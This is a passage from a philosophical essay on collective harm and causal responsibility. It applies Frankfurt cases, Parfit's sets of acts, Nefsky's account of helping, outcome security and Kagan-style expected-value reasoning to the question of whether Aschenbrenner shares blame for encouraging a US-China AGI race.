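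Her last point is much weaker for the AI race, because neither the United States nor China could plausibly say that the race would go on just the same without it. So a defender of the essay has a better reason to blame governments than Sinnott-Armstrong's driver has. But governments act through people, many of whom have the same excuse as the author. When the House voted by a huge majority to create its committee on China, each member in favour could say that the committee would have existed without their vote. If that excuse always works, a decision gets harder to blame on anyone as more people support it.

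Barry and Øverland describe another problem with letting every member off. Suppose someone could still save Robinson, but only by imposing a heavy burden on the people shovelling. It seems fair to make them bear a much heavier burden than a passer-by who has nothing to do with the lake. Anyone who thinks the shovellers have done nothing wrong has to either deny this or explain why they are liable for more.

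### When the result was inevitable

Another challenge concerns the closely related principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with cases in which a person has no alternative but never finds out.

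In Fischer's version, Sam tells Jack that he plans to kill the mayor. Jack is keen on the plan but worries that Sam will lose his nerve, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with it if he wavers. Sam never wavers, so the device does nothing, and he kills the mayor. Sam couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as much to blame as if there had been no device.

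If that is right, a back-up that never acts doesn't excuse the person who acted. This matters for the argument that somebody else would have written the essay, because another author with a similar unpublished draft would be like Jack's device. If Aschenbrenner's essay was what persuaded people, the unused draft doesn't obviously reduce his responsibility for persuading them.

But the case doesn't by itself refute the no-difference principle, because someone can be responsible for an act without being responsible for its result. Van Inwagen can agree that Sam is to blame for shooting the mayor, and perhaps for the particular way the mayor died, while denying that he is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead. Fischer replies that this confuses the fact that the mayor was killed with the fact that the mayor was going to be killed one way or another. Sam isn't responsible for the second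 fact, which was Jack's doing, but he may still be responsible for the first.

The claim that "the race was coming anyway" can lead to the same confusion. If the United States would have entered an AGI race sooner or later, Aschenbrenner is obviously not to blame for that, but he may still bear some responsibility for the fact that it did enter one.

Fischer still has to explain why the drunk man with the serum isn't responsible for the villagers' deaths. He looks at the process that actually took place, ignores any back-ups that stayed idle, and asks whether a different act would have changed the result. The boat sank, so catching it would have saved nobody. In a second version of the story, the boat arrives safely, but a device like Jack's would have made the man get drunk if he had been about to stay sober. He still can't save the villagers, but Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible,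 because if we ignore the idle device, catching the boat would have saved them. This version is useful because the man never meant to hurt anyone, so our judgement of him can't come from a wicked intention.

On this account, the essay's role in events matters more than whether the race was inevitable. If officials had firmly made up their minds before they read it, Aschenbrenner is like the man whose boat sank. If the essay persuaded them, but something else would have done so without it, he is like the man in the changed story. Fischer admits that he has no conclusive argument, and someone who is sure that both men are innocent can keep van Inwagen's principle.

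More recently, van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, has defended a condition that is easier to meet. He argues that something is a person's fault only if they failed to do something they should have done and were able to do. In his example, Henry promises to feed a cat but goes to stay with the president instead. The cat's death is Henry's fault only if he was able to feed it. The condition requires that a person could have acted differently, but not that they could have changed the result. Both assassins in the first story could have held their fire, and Aschenbrenner could have left the essay unpublished. So the newer condition doesn't excuse any of them, and defenders of line 2 have to rely on the 1978 one.

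### Parfit's sets of acts

Parfit once offered a way to condemn each assassin that didn't depend on intentions. *Reasons and Persons* says that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The two assassins together made the victim worse off, though neither did individually. The idea seems to suit race rhetoric, since it would let critics blame an author for joining in even if that author made no difference.

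Blaming an act for belonging to a harmful set requires a rule for who belongs to the set. Parfit's rule picked out the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That works for two assassins. At Robinson's lake, at least 12 of the 51 would have to stay at home to leave fewer than 40 loads. Any 12 will do, so about 159 billion groups tie for smallest, and the rule doesn't choose between them. According to Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Parfit later admitted that his rules leave out the very acts he wanted them to cover. She also thinks that identifying the members correctly wouldn't be enough. Tom can ask why his load should count as part of what drowned Robinson if it made no difference, and we would also need to explain why belonging to the set makes his act wrong.

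Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, doubts that the two assassins harm the victim in Parfit's sense, even as a pair. Parfit assumes that if they hadn't both fired, neither would have, but one of them might still have fired, and then the victim would have died anyway.

Petersson suggests a causal rule instead. An act belongs to the set if it starts a process that tends towards the harm, even if something else would have caused the harm anyway. He has in mind cases like the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. The people who overfished it needn't have shared a union or a plan, so only their effect on the fish could put them in the same set. But then, if it was wrong to fish, it was wrong because of what the fishing tended to do, and belonging to the set adds nothing to the explanation.

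The same is true of essays. If the set contains every text that says America must beat China, it includes blog posts that nobody read. If it contains only texts that tended to push officials towards a race, critics have to show that Aschenbrenner's essay did, and once they have shown that, they no longer need the set.

Jackson objects that the sets bring in something irrelevant. If one assassin doesn't fire, the victim still dies, and the only change is who does the killing. Someone who judges acts by their consequences has no obvious reason to care about that. By 1988, Parfit largely agreed, and wrote of his earlier argument that "the mistake was mine". He still thought the two men had acted wrongly together, but he no longer thought it followed that each had.

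### Whether it is arbitrary to call one contribution surplus

Tiefensee keeps the idea that everyone who contributes is responsible, but argues for it differently. In her toy example, 30 units of carbon dioxide are enough to trigger climate change. Charles emits 10, Elizabeth 15, Philip 20 and Harry 10, for a total of 55. Four combinations reach 30 but would fall short if any member were removed: Charles and Philip; Elizabeth and Philip; Philip and Harry; and Charles, Elizabeth and Harry. Charles says his driving makes no difference, and he is right, because two of the combinations don't include him.

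But Elizabeth, Philip and Harry can all say the same. The combinations differ only in whose driving they contain, and Tiefensee thinks this difference is morally irrelevant unless, say, one of the drivers has promised to stop. So it is arbitrary for Charles to treat his own driving as the surplus and theirs as the cause, and either all four are responsible or none is.

To rule out "none", she imagines that only Charles and Philip drive. Together they emit exactly 30 units, so both are clearly responsible. Then Elizabeth and Harry start driving too. She finds it implausible that this should remove Charles and Philip's responsibility, when the only change is that more people are doing the same thing.

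The first half of this argument is strong. It rules out a common defence of the essay, that other people's speeches and reports caused the race and Aschenbrenner's essay was superfluous. Unless there is some reason to count his essay last, any of the others could equally be called superfluous.

The second half of the argument is less secure. Charles could prevent the harm by stopping when only two people drive, but not when four do. Supporters of the no-difference principle think this difference matters, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already doubt the principle. Still, it is uncomfortable to hold that people can lose responsibility for a harm because others have joined in.

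Timing can give a reason to put one contribution last. Suppose Philip drives first, then Elizabeth, then Charles, then Harry, and the total reaches 35 before Charles sets off. Charles can then blame Philip and Elizabeth without being arbitrary, because they drove before the damage was done and he didn't. Tiefensee accepts this, saying that if climate change was triggered 40 years ago, Charles isn't responsible for it today, although he would share responsibility for any worse stage that his driving helped to bring about.

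Essays have publication dates, but whether Aschenbrenner can make the same excuse depends on how texts influence their readers. Votes also arrive in order, but officials count them together when the polls close. If a candidate wins by 60 votes to 40, a supporter who voted at nine in the morning contributed no more to the result than one who voted at five in the afternoon. Texts are like votes when people read several over a few years and then make a decision with all of them in mind. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI may have decided this way in 2024. If so, the most recent text isn't automatically the surplus one, and Tiefensee's argument still applies.

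If a briefing in 2023 fully convinced an official that the United States was in a race to AGI, the essay came too late to convince that official. So the relevant order is the one in which people changed their minds, and publication dates are a poor guide to it.

Order also affects what people can know. A voter who has seen that a candidate already has 60 of the 100 votes knows that one more won't matter, which the early voters couldn't have known. This difference isn't arbitrary. But then the late voter's excuse is what they knew, and casting a surplus vote isn't enough to excuse someone without that knowledge.

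### Reasons beforehand and blame afterwards

Tiefensee attacks the principle that if an act makes no difference to a harm, the harm gives nobody a moral reason not to do it. This differs slightly from line 2 because it is for someone deciding what to do, while line 2 is about how to judge them afterwards, and one could be true without the other.

In an example of Parfit's, ten miners are trapped by rising floodwater. They are all in either Shaft A or Shaft B, with equal chances, and a rescuer has time to close only one of three gates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuer should close the third. One man then dies who would have lived if the rescuer had closed the right one of the other two gates, so the choice made a difference to his death. But nobody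 would blame the rescuer, who couldn't have known which gate that was.

The reverse can happen too. In another of Parfit's examples, people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. If the cart is already full, another pint only makes it overflow, so there is no reason to add one. Now suppose someone selfishly keeps their pint without checking whether the cart is full. It is, so the men lose nothing, but we can still think badly of that person.

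The essay's defenders need the principle about blame. The principle about reasons would help them only if Aschenbrenner had good grounds in June 2024 for believing that the race would go the same way whatever he wrote. Line 1 doesn't imply that he did. It could be true because of things he was in no position to know, such as what officials had already concluded in private or the attention that DeepSeek's R1 would get. His essay also treated the timing of a government programme as still open.

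### What is left of the second premise

Line 2 is very hard to believe as a rule for every case. If it is a claim about responsibility for results, it implies that nobody is responsible for the death of a mayor whom two men murdered. The best way to make that acceptable is to base blame only on intentions and beliefs, but then line 1 doesn't help the defence.

Narrower versions are much more plausible. An act that comes after a harm is complete carries no blame for that harm. An author also has a good excuse if they know, on good grounds, that a text can't make things worse and they have a decent reason to publish it. The first version covers only harms that were complete before the essay appeared. The second might cover more, depending on what Aschenbrenner knew.

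Barry and Øverland take a middle position on contributions to a surplus, and it seems about right. They think that if Robinson will drown anyway, Tom may tip his waste into the lake when that is the only way to save someone else's life, but not just to help a friend tidy her garden. If Robinson's life depended on Tom's choice, Tom couldn't tip in the waste even to save the other person. So if the race was coming regardless, Aschenbrenner still needed a justification for publishing, though a less weighty one than someone whose essay would start a race.

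## Contributing without making a difference

Robinson will drown whether or not Tom tips his waste into the lake. If Tom still needs a justification for tipping it, there must be some reason against it other than saving Robinson's life. Perhaps Tom's load helps to drown Robinson even though it isn't needed, or makes the drowning harder to avert. Perhaps Tom risks his waste being part of what floods the island. Or perhaps the reason is that he joined in. Philosophers have built a theory on each of these ideas, and the theories have different implications for an essay published when a race was nearly certain.

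### Helping while the outcome is open

Julia Nefsky developed her theory for a version of Parfit's water cart case in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to give to ten thousand thirsty men. The men will share the water equally, and if everyone gives, their suffering ends. But one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little for him to feel any difference. So each person can ask what the point of giving is.

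Many philosophers answer that a pint must make some difference after all, or at least have a chance of making one. Nefsky thinks this is sometimes false, and instead rejects the assumption that an act can help to bring something about only if it makes a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who votes for Hillary Clinton because they want her to beat Donald Trump. This voter probably doesn't expect one ballot to decide the result, but still thinks of the vote as a small step towards Clinton's victory.

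However, an act can play a part in causing an outcome without helping. Suppose a driver has paid for parking until six o'clock, when it becomes free, and puts in more money anyway. The police see time left on the meter and don't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason he doesn't get a ticket, but it was useless. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes Nefsky's test for whether an act helps. An act that could be part of what causes an outcome helps only if, when it is done, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few acts of that kind are done. The extra money fails the test because a lack of money in the meter could not have led to a ticket after six.

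For an essay, the test is whether the harmful policy could still have failed for lack of advocates when the essay was published. Policies already in place could no longer fail that way. But a national programme to build AGI had little public support outside Silicon Valley, and the commission that later proposed one hadn't yet done so. Aschenbrenner's essay could therefore have helped to bring about the proposal, even if the commissioners turned out to have more than enough other reasons.

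Nefsky thinks the duty to avoid such contributions is what Kant called an imperfect duty, which people meet by acting in a certain way often enough rather than every time they can. Someone who cares about the climate has to drive less, but no particular Sunday drive is wrong. She thinks it is usually a mistake to judge a single act in these cases, which is awkward for critics who single out one essay. But a long essay aimed at the most powerful people in the country differs from a Sunday drive because most authors get few chances to publish one, so they can't easily make up for it by holding back on other occasions.

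Nefsky (2023) restates her position in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* and contrasts "open" cases with "closed" ones. The desert case is open, but it would be closed if Bill Gates had installed a perfectly reliable machine to fill the cart whether or not anybody gave. She argues that people must have more reason to give in the open case, and that a theory can't explain this if it looks only at what giving expresses or whom the giver joins, since those are the same in both. She allows that contributing to an inevitable harm may also be wrong, but she treats that as a separate problem, which she illustrates with George's job in weapons research.

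Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that Nefsky's appeal to helping fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky objects that theories based on the chance of making a difference often give people only a very weak reason to act, which a little pleasure or convenience can outweigh. Asker thinks the reason to help can be just as weak, because Nefsky makes it depend on how serious the outcome is, how large the contribution would be, and how uncertain the outcome still is. Not buying a chicken has only a small chance of helping to close factory farms, and the contribution would be small. A new law could close them without any change in shopping habits, and a fall in sales might not close them if producers found new markets.

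A supporter of Nefsky could say that helping is always a strong reason, whatever the odds. Asker replies that people who rely on a tiny chance of making a difference could likewise say that such a chance is always a strong reason. This seems right, but the objection weakens the case against an influential essay less than the case against buying a chicken, because the essay's possible contribution is much larger. The objection also applies more to the charge that an essay contributed to the race as a whole than to the charge that it influenced a commission's top recommendation. Money, chips and Chinese progress had far more to do with the race than any essay could, but what the commission's members had been reading might have strongly influenced their choice.

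Fanciullo has a different objection. Suppose nobody else near the desert has any water, but a machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding your pint seems pointless, because the men's relief depends entirely on the machine. Yet the men might still suffer for lack of water in the cart, so by Nefsky's test it seems you should give. She could answer that a machine doesn't act, so the men wouldn't suffer because of too few acts of giving. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release one pint as a person would be to give one. It would be strange if a pint could help when added to other people's water but not when added to the machines'.

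If America's entry into an AGI race depended almost entirely on whether a Chinese company produced a frightening enough model, writing an essay about the race was like adding a pint to the single machine's 9,999. If it depended on many people slowly changing their minds, the essay was more like one person's pint among many.

### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, think that Nefsky's theory implies people have reasons they don't have. In their example, you and Sally are on a game show, on opposite sides of a wall. If you both raise a hand at the signal, or both keep your hands down, you each win a million dollars. Otherwise you both get nothing. Sally raises her hand, so you clearly had no reason to keep yours down. But she might have kept hers down, and then keeping yours down would have helped. Nefsky's theory therefore implies that you had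 a reason to keep your hand down, even though doing so would have lost you both the money.

Gunnemyr and Touborg say instead that you have a reason to do one thing rather than another if doing the first makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure. An outcome that happens is more secure the more things would have to be different to prevent it, and one that doesn't happen is more secure the closer it came to happening.

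They test this on a case in which three people own boats on a fragile lake. If two or more of them use a cheap, toxic paint, the lake's ecosystem collapses. All three use it. None of them could have saved the lake alone, because two would have had to use safe paint instead. If one owner had used safe paint, only one more would have had to switch. The lake would still have died, but it would have been closer to surviving, so each owner had a reason to use safe paint.

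The same counting works for texts. Suppose a policy of racing to AGI keeps its support as long as at least 20 prominent people argue for it, and 29 already do. Ten of them would have to stop before the policy lost its support. If another prominent person publishes an essay arguing for the policy, the total rises to 30, and eleven would have to stop. The policy survives with or without the essay, but the essay makes it more secure, and that counts against publishing it if the policy is harmful.

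In this example, the number eleven also determines each text's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure, which is 1/11. That degree shrinks towards zero as the surplus grows, whereas for Gunnemyr and Touborg every added text still makes the policy more secure by one. They deliberately leave open how strong the resulting reason is. Without some measure of strength, raising the number from ten to eleven counts against an author just as raising it from 1,000 to 1,001 does, and it is hard to believe that the second matters as much.

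Extra security more plausibly matters in politics than at Robinson's lake. Robinson's drowning is a single event, but a government has to maintain a policy, and opponents can try to reverse it. Reversing it is harder if they have to win over or outlast eleven prominent supporters instead of ten, even if the policy would have passed in the same week without the eleventh.

Whether the theory is right depends on which possibilities we should consider. Someone who says "the race was coming anyway" keeps everyone else's behaviour fixed and changes only Aschenbrenner's. Gunnemyr and Touborg accept that the reason disappears if we do this. If the other 29 are certain to speak, nothing the thirtieth author does can bring the policy down. They argue that we should also consider the others acting differently, since they have choices too.

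They argue for this from a principle of "moral harmony". If everyone involved does what they have reason to do, the result should be the best they could have achieved together. So if the boat owners could have saved a lake that died, at least one of them must have acted against a reason. Since all three are in the same position, all three did. This explains well what is odd about 30 authors who each say that their own text was harmless because of the other 29. But Jackson, who thinks that the morality of an act depends on the difference it makes, can reject the principle. He can say that people sometimes produce a bad result together although none of them had a reason to act differently. The security theory is therefore more useful for explaining a belief that surplus contributions matter than for persuading someone who doesn't share it.

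The theory doesn't need an exact threshold. Suppose 6,000 other people have each given a pint of water to the men in the desert, and the men's suffering ends completely at 9,000 pints. Your pint reduces the number still needed from 3,000 to 2,999. Nobody can say exactly where suffering ends, but wherever we draw the line, your pint brings the men closer to it. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this to a plane flying into a cloud, which clearly gets closer even though there may be no exact moment when it enters.

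*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a newer paper in Philosophy & Public Affairs, applies the idea to harms where there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful, or whether one more contribution played any causal role. It argues that we still have some reason not to make such harms more secure, even when our acts don't settle the outcome or change its probability in any straightforward way. Rivalry between governments could easily be like this. Nobody could identify the speech that turned competition into an arms race, and perhaps no speech did. An essay that moved the two countries closer to an arms race would still count against its author.

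Even so, that isn't enough for blame. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) discusses a lawn much like the one Ben crossed and argues that people often have a reason not to take the short cut. But Gunnemyr holds someone blameworthy for an outcome only if their poor quality of will helped to cause it.

### The risk of being among the actual causes

Barry and Øverland designed their proposal for Robinson II, a case in which 51 people each shovel one load and 40 loads are enough to flood the island. They say the reason against joining in is stronger the worse the harm is and the more likely one's own act is to belong to the set of conditions that actually produces it. If the loads take effect one at a time and Tom can't predict the order, the probability that his is among the first 40 is 40/51, or about 78%. If 100 people were shovelling, it would be 40%.

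For the 30 texts with a threshold of 20, the same reasoning gives each text a probability of 20/30, or 2/3. With 100 texts, it would be 1/5. So under this proposal, unlike the security theory, a large surplus weakens the reason against adding another text. But the reason weakens more slowly than the degree of responsibility, which is only 1/81 for 100 texts.

Barry and Øverland don't think that acting with many others weakens the reason any further. If it took all 51 people to drown Robinson, and all of them knew it, Barry and Øverland see no clear ground for blaming any one of them less than someone who drowned him alone. So the involvement of others excuses someone only to the extent that it makes that person less likely to be among the actual causes.

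Barry and Øverland think the reason not to contribute to a harm is weaker when the harm will happen anyway. In one case, someone fires a revolver with 51 chambers, one of them loaded, at a stranger's head. In another, someone joins 50 others in shooting at a person whom one bullet will kill. Each may have a 1/51 chance of being the killer, but Barry and Øverland think the first act is much worse, because the stranger will live unless the gun goes off, whereas the other victim will die anyway. They also think that someone who makes money by contributing when others are already doing enough to cause the harm should share it with the victims or their relatives.

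Jackson's objection to Parfit's sets also applies here, because Robinson dies either way and Tom's choice affects only who kills him. Barry and Øverland offer their proposal as a plausible account of what many people already believe, not as a refutation of this kind of scepticism. It succeeds as such an account, because it explains why Tom still has some reason, though a weaker one than he would have if his load were needed.

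The actual set is also harder to identify when the contributions are texts. We know roughly how waste raises water, so a close enough look could show whose loads flooded the island, but persuasion leaves no such physical evidence. If a commissioner reads 30 texts and decides with all of them in mind, all 30 may belong to the actual set, and the two-in-three figure no longer applies. The relevant probability is then the chance that the people deciding will read the text and be influenced by it.

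This makes the proposal easier to apply to Aschenbrenner. He only needed to expect that his essay had a fair chance of being among the things that changed officials' minds, not that it would be decisive. Unlike an unknown blogger, he couldn't reasonably put that chance near zero, because he was a former OpenAI researcher who wrote at length about what Washington should do and clearly wanted people there to read it. If the race is as harmful as the critics think, even a modest chance gave him a reason not to publish the parts that encouraged it, unless there was an important enough reason to publish them.

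### Taking part in something together

Christopher Kutz's "Complicity" (2000) bases responsibility on taking part in a joint project, rather than on influence or probability. As Nefsky explains the theory, people act together when each intends to do their part in the project and their ideas of it overlap enough. If you fill a bucket with water so that we can build a sandcastle, you are taking part, but not if you fill it to pour over my head. Everyone who takes part is an "inclusive author" of what the group does, which means they can truthfully say "we did it" and have to answer for the consequences, including unintended ones.

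In one of Kutz's cases, two people are having a picnic. While one gets the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The person at the car did nothing to the flowers, but the two were having the picnic together. Kutz thinks this person owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help paying for the damage, though less than the person who spread the blanket.

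Kutz recognises that people can cause collective harm without a shared project, as drivers do to the climate, and calls such harms "unstructured". Much race rhetoric seems to fit this description, because the people behind it had different aims. Zuckerberg wanted to discourage regulation, Schmidt's commission wanted a bigger budget for military AI, and Sacks wanted the world, including China, to run on American technology. A dozen people who want a new bridge are running a campaign if they sign a petition together, but not if they write separately to a newspaper, each for their own reasons. Most of the people who warned about China were closer to the letter-writers.

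But Aschenbrenner's essay looks more like a call for a petition. He predicts a national project to build AGI, urges readers to accept that America must lead, and tells the people involved not to bungle it. Someone who publishes that may well intend to do their part in a shared American effort, even if others have yet to join. If others did join and the effort fed an arms race, Kutz's theory would make Aschenbrenner among those accountable for it. Unlike the person getting the drinks, he had reason to expect damage, because he had written that a close race was the most dangerous situation of all. A lobbyist who mentioned China to avoid a regulation could more plausibly claim that there was no common plan.

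Even then, a person can be accountable for something without having done wrong. Kutz uses "accountability" to mean the response that others may fairly expect, such as an apology or help with repairs, rather than what someone deserves. Nefsky doubts that the theory can explain why an act was wrong if it made no difference. She also asks how a useless contribution could count as doing one's part. If an essay did nothing to advance the American effort, it is unclear why it counts as part of that effort. If it counts because it expressed support, wearing a badge with the same message would count just as much, and we would have no reason against publishing essays in particular.

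Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren have tried to include people who share no project. On their view, it is enough to add to the quantity that causes the outcome when there is enough of it, such as the water in the cart. Nefsky replies with a story about two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten, and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. The quarter would add to the quantity that matters, but there is no moral reason to put it in.

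In another of her cases, villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and you jump in to save him. Your body raises the water by an amount too small to affect him. The view implies that you have joined in the drowning, which is absurd. It would have the same problem with race rhetoric. If the relevant quantity is how often officials hear about an AI race with China, then people who write articles against the race add to that quantity too.

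### When the race was nearly certain

Suppose by June 2024 there was already a 95% chance that Washington would commit to beating China to AGI. On Nefsky's view, the outcome was still open, so an essay could have helped bring it about, but the reason against publishing was weaker than it would have been at even odds. At 100%, that reason would have disappeared, even if the essay was what actually persuaded people. Asker illustrates this with a sinking ship. The passengers bail out enough water to save it, but infallible pumps would have started just in time if they hadn't. The bailing was part of what saved the ship, but it was superfluous.

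Asker points out in a note that it also matters why an outcome is nearly certain. If it is nearly certain because many people will contribute, each contribution is very likely to be part of what brings it about, so the reason to contribute to a good outcome might even be stronger. The reason is weaker if something else will bring the outcome about anyway.

This creates a difficulty when the outcome is a harm. If dozens of other authors were about to argue for a race, a critic will point out that publishing was very likely to help the race along, and a defender will point out that keeping quiet was very unlikely to help prevent it. Nefsky aims to explain how people could together avoid a harm, which seems to favour the defender.

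Security depends on how much would have to change to stop an outcome, not on how probable the outcome is. If one president has to approve a programme and is 95% likely to do so, the programme is probable but not secure, because a single change of mind would stop it. If 30 senators support it and 20 would be enough, it is secure even if several of them are wavering. So on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, an essay can count as a contribution even when nobody else was going to act differently, as long as they could have.

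The theories come apart further if we separate a nearly certain race from one that was bound to happen, and both from the case of officials who had already decided:

| Theory | Race nearly certain, officials undecided | Race certain, but the essay persuades officials | Officials had already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefsky | Counts, but weakly | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Gunnemyr and Touborg | Counts | Counts if other people could have stopped the race | Counts only if it makes the decision harder to reverse |
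| Barry and Øverland | Counts according to the chance of persuading them | Counts, at a discount | Doesn't count |
| Kutz | Counts if there was a joint project | Counts if there was a joint project | Counts if there was a joint project |

Barry and Øverland's answer in the middle column seems the most believable. An essay that changed an official's mind seems to count for something, even if DeepSeek would have changed it seven months later. But DeepSeek also seems to affect how strong the reason against publishing was.

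Aschenbrenner didn't know whether the outcome was already settled. According to Asker, Nefsky holds that people in this position still have a reason, at least from their own point of view, to act as if they could help. Asker adds that they need good grounds for thinking they could. Aschenbrenner had some, since his essay treated the date of an American project as still open.

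## The chance that one essay tips the balance

Even if a race was very likely in June 2024, an author could have asked how likely one more essay was to tip the balance, and how much harm would follow if it did. An act's expected effect is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of causing 100 deaths therefore has the same expected effect as a certainty of causing one. So an author may still be wrong to publish an essay that will probably change nothing.

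An act's expected effect, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, depends on how bad the outcome would be and counts only the cases where the act makes a difference.

### A crate of 25 chickens

The best-known argument of this kind, in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), concerns a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after he has sold 25. Most purchases therefore seem to have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises, but every 25th purchase triggers an order for 25 more.

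A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected effect is

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

This is only a first approximation, because the butcher's order depends on the day's total, not the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. Even the 50th buyer makes no difference, because the 51st would have taken that place. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them makes a difference, because 49 sales would have meant only one crate. For a customer with no idea of the total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, so the expected effect of buying is still one chicken.

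One chicken is also the average effect of a purchase (the total effect of all the purchases divided by their number), because the butcher orders about as many chickens as he sells. The expected and average effects match whatever the size of the crate. If he ordered chickens by the hundred, a customer would be a quarter as likely to trigger an order, but each order would be four times as large.

Kagan allows for an exception. Suppose you have proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Your purchase would be the 67th and would change nothing, so its expected effect on chickens is zero. Kagan accepts that someone who judges acts by their consequences can't then object to the purchase, unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. That qualification matters little for a shopper, but the whole purpose of a political essay is usually to encourage other people.

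Thresholds are also rarer in government policy than in the butcher's chicken orders. The butcher reaches a new one every 25 sales, so no customer is ever far from one. A government usually adopts a policy only once, so if far more people have argued for it than were needed, a single essay may be far from any threshold.

### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, uses this kind of gap to attack Kagan's argument. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, the 5,000 extra shirts ought to make up for the small chance of triggering them, so that buying one shirt leads on average to about one more. But the chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy a shirt this month is far below 1 in 5,000, so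 the expected effect of buying one is practically nothing.

Kagan's figure of 1 in 25 depends on having no idea where the total will fall. We often have some idea, and Budolfson thinks the distance between the likely total and the tipping point usually matters much more than the number of people involved. That distance doesn't have to be huge, as long as we can rely on it.

This is the most useful version of the claim that the race was coming anyway. It requires only that the race had enough surplus support to give one essay a negligible chance of mattering, not that the race was certain.

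Suppose a harmful policy passes if at least 20 texts support it, and someone writing one more text expects about 30 others, 10 more than needed. The number of others follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of the time it falls between 25 and 35. An ordinary text is decisive only if there are exactly 19 others, while a text that counts as much as five ordinary ones is decisive if there are between 15 and 19.

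| Other texts expected | Standard deviation | Policy passes without this text | An ordinary text is decisive | A text counting as five is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 98% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 5 | 99.998% | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 30 | 10 | 85% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| 40 | 10 | 98% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

An author who expects 30 other texts can be 98% sure that the policy will pass without theirs. But an influential text has a 1.7% chance of being decisive, because it would get the policy passed in nearly all the cases where it would otherwise fail. If the policy does 1,000 units of harm, the text's expected harm is 17 units. That is trivial if the policy is a minor tax, but not if it could contribute to a war.

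If the author expected 40 other texts, the chance that an ordinary text tips the balance would nearly disappear. Its expected harm would be about 0.01 units, while the average harm per text would be 25. Budolfson is right that the two can be very different, but the expected harm can also be higher than the average. If the author expected exactly 20 other texts, an ordinary one would be decisive about 8% of the time, and its expected harm would be 78 units, compared with an average of 50.

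### How sure the author can be

The last two rows of the table keep the same expected totals but double the standard deviation. With 40 other texts expected, this raises an ordinary text's chance of being decisive from 0.001% to 0.4%, an increase of more than 300 times. Someone who argues that there was already plenty of support therefore also has to say how confident an author could have been of that.

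Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends Kagan's approach, argues in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that buffers make a person's choice irrelevant only if other people's behaviour is stable or very predictable. When a social movement is trying to change what people buy, a shopper can't be so sure that the total will stay far from a threshold. The same is true of opinion about AI in 2024, which was changing quickly.

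In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), Isaacs, Lerner and Russell support Kagan's conclusion with data. They accept Budolfson's T-shirt example but deny that buying chicken is much like it. According to one estimate, if Americans bought another million chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. For the purchases to add up to that total, at least some must have an effect of 0.76 of a chicken or more. Nobody knows to within a few million how many chickens Americans will eat this year. Suppose the best guess is 9.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even if farms respond only in large jumps, the expected effect of buying one chicken is at least 0.68 of a chicken, averaged over how close the next jump might be.

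They also answer the objection that a small signal gets lost on the way. Imagine that shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and only one bird in ten arrives. A single purchase then has a tenth of the effect it would otherwise have, but so do a million purchases. Likewise, if officials see only one in ten articles about China, the expected effect of one article and the total effect of all of them fall in the same proportion. A defender of Aschenbrenner's essay therefore can't claim both that articles hardly ever reach officials and that the many earlier articles had already persuaded them.

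Part of their case doesn't apply to essays. They think the chicken market is more like a million separate shops than one big one, so what happens elsewhere hardly affects what your purchase does. A national programme to build AGI depends on a few decisions in Washington, which makes it more like Richard's business. Their point about uncertainty still applies, provided the essay's author was uncertain.

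In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell raises another difficulty for people who rely on buffers by asking how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through one. If the answer is more than could ever be persuaded, changing is pointless for the group as well as for each individual, so what is sensible for one person doesn't conflict with what is sensible for all of them. In the invented example with 30 texts, eleven authors would have had to hold back, and that many people might well know each other and talk. If the number had been eleven thousand, it would be much harder to hold even the whole group responsible for failing to stop the policy.

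### Thresholds that nobody can find

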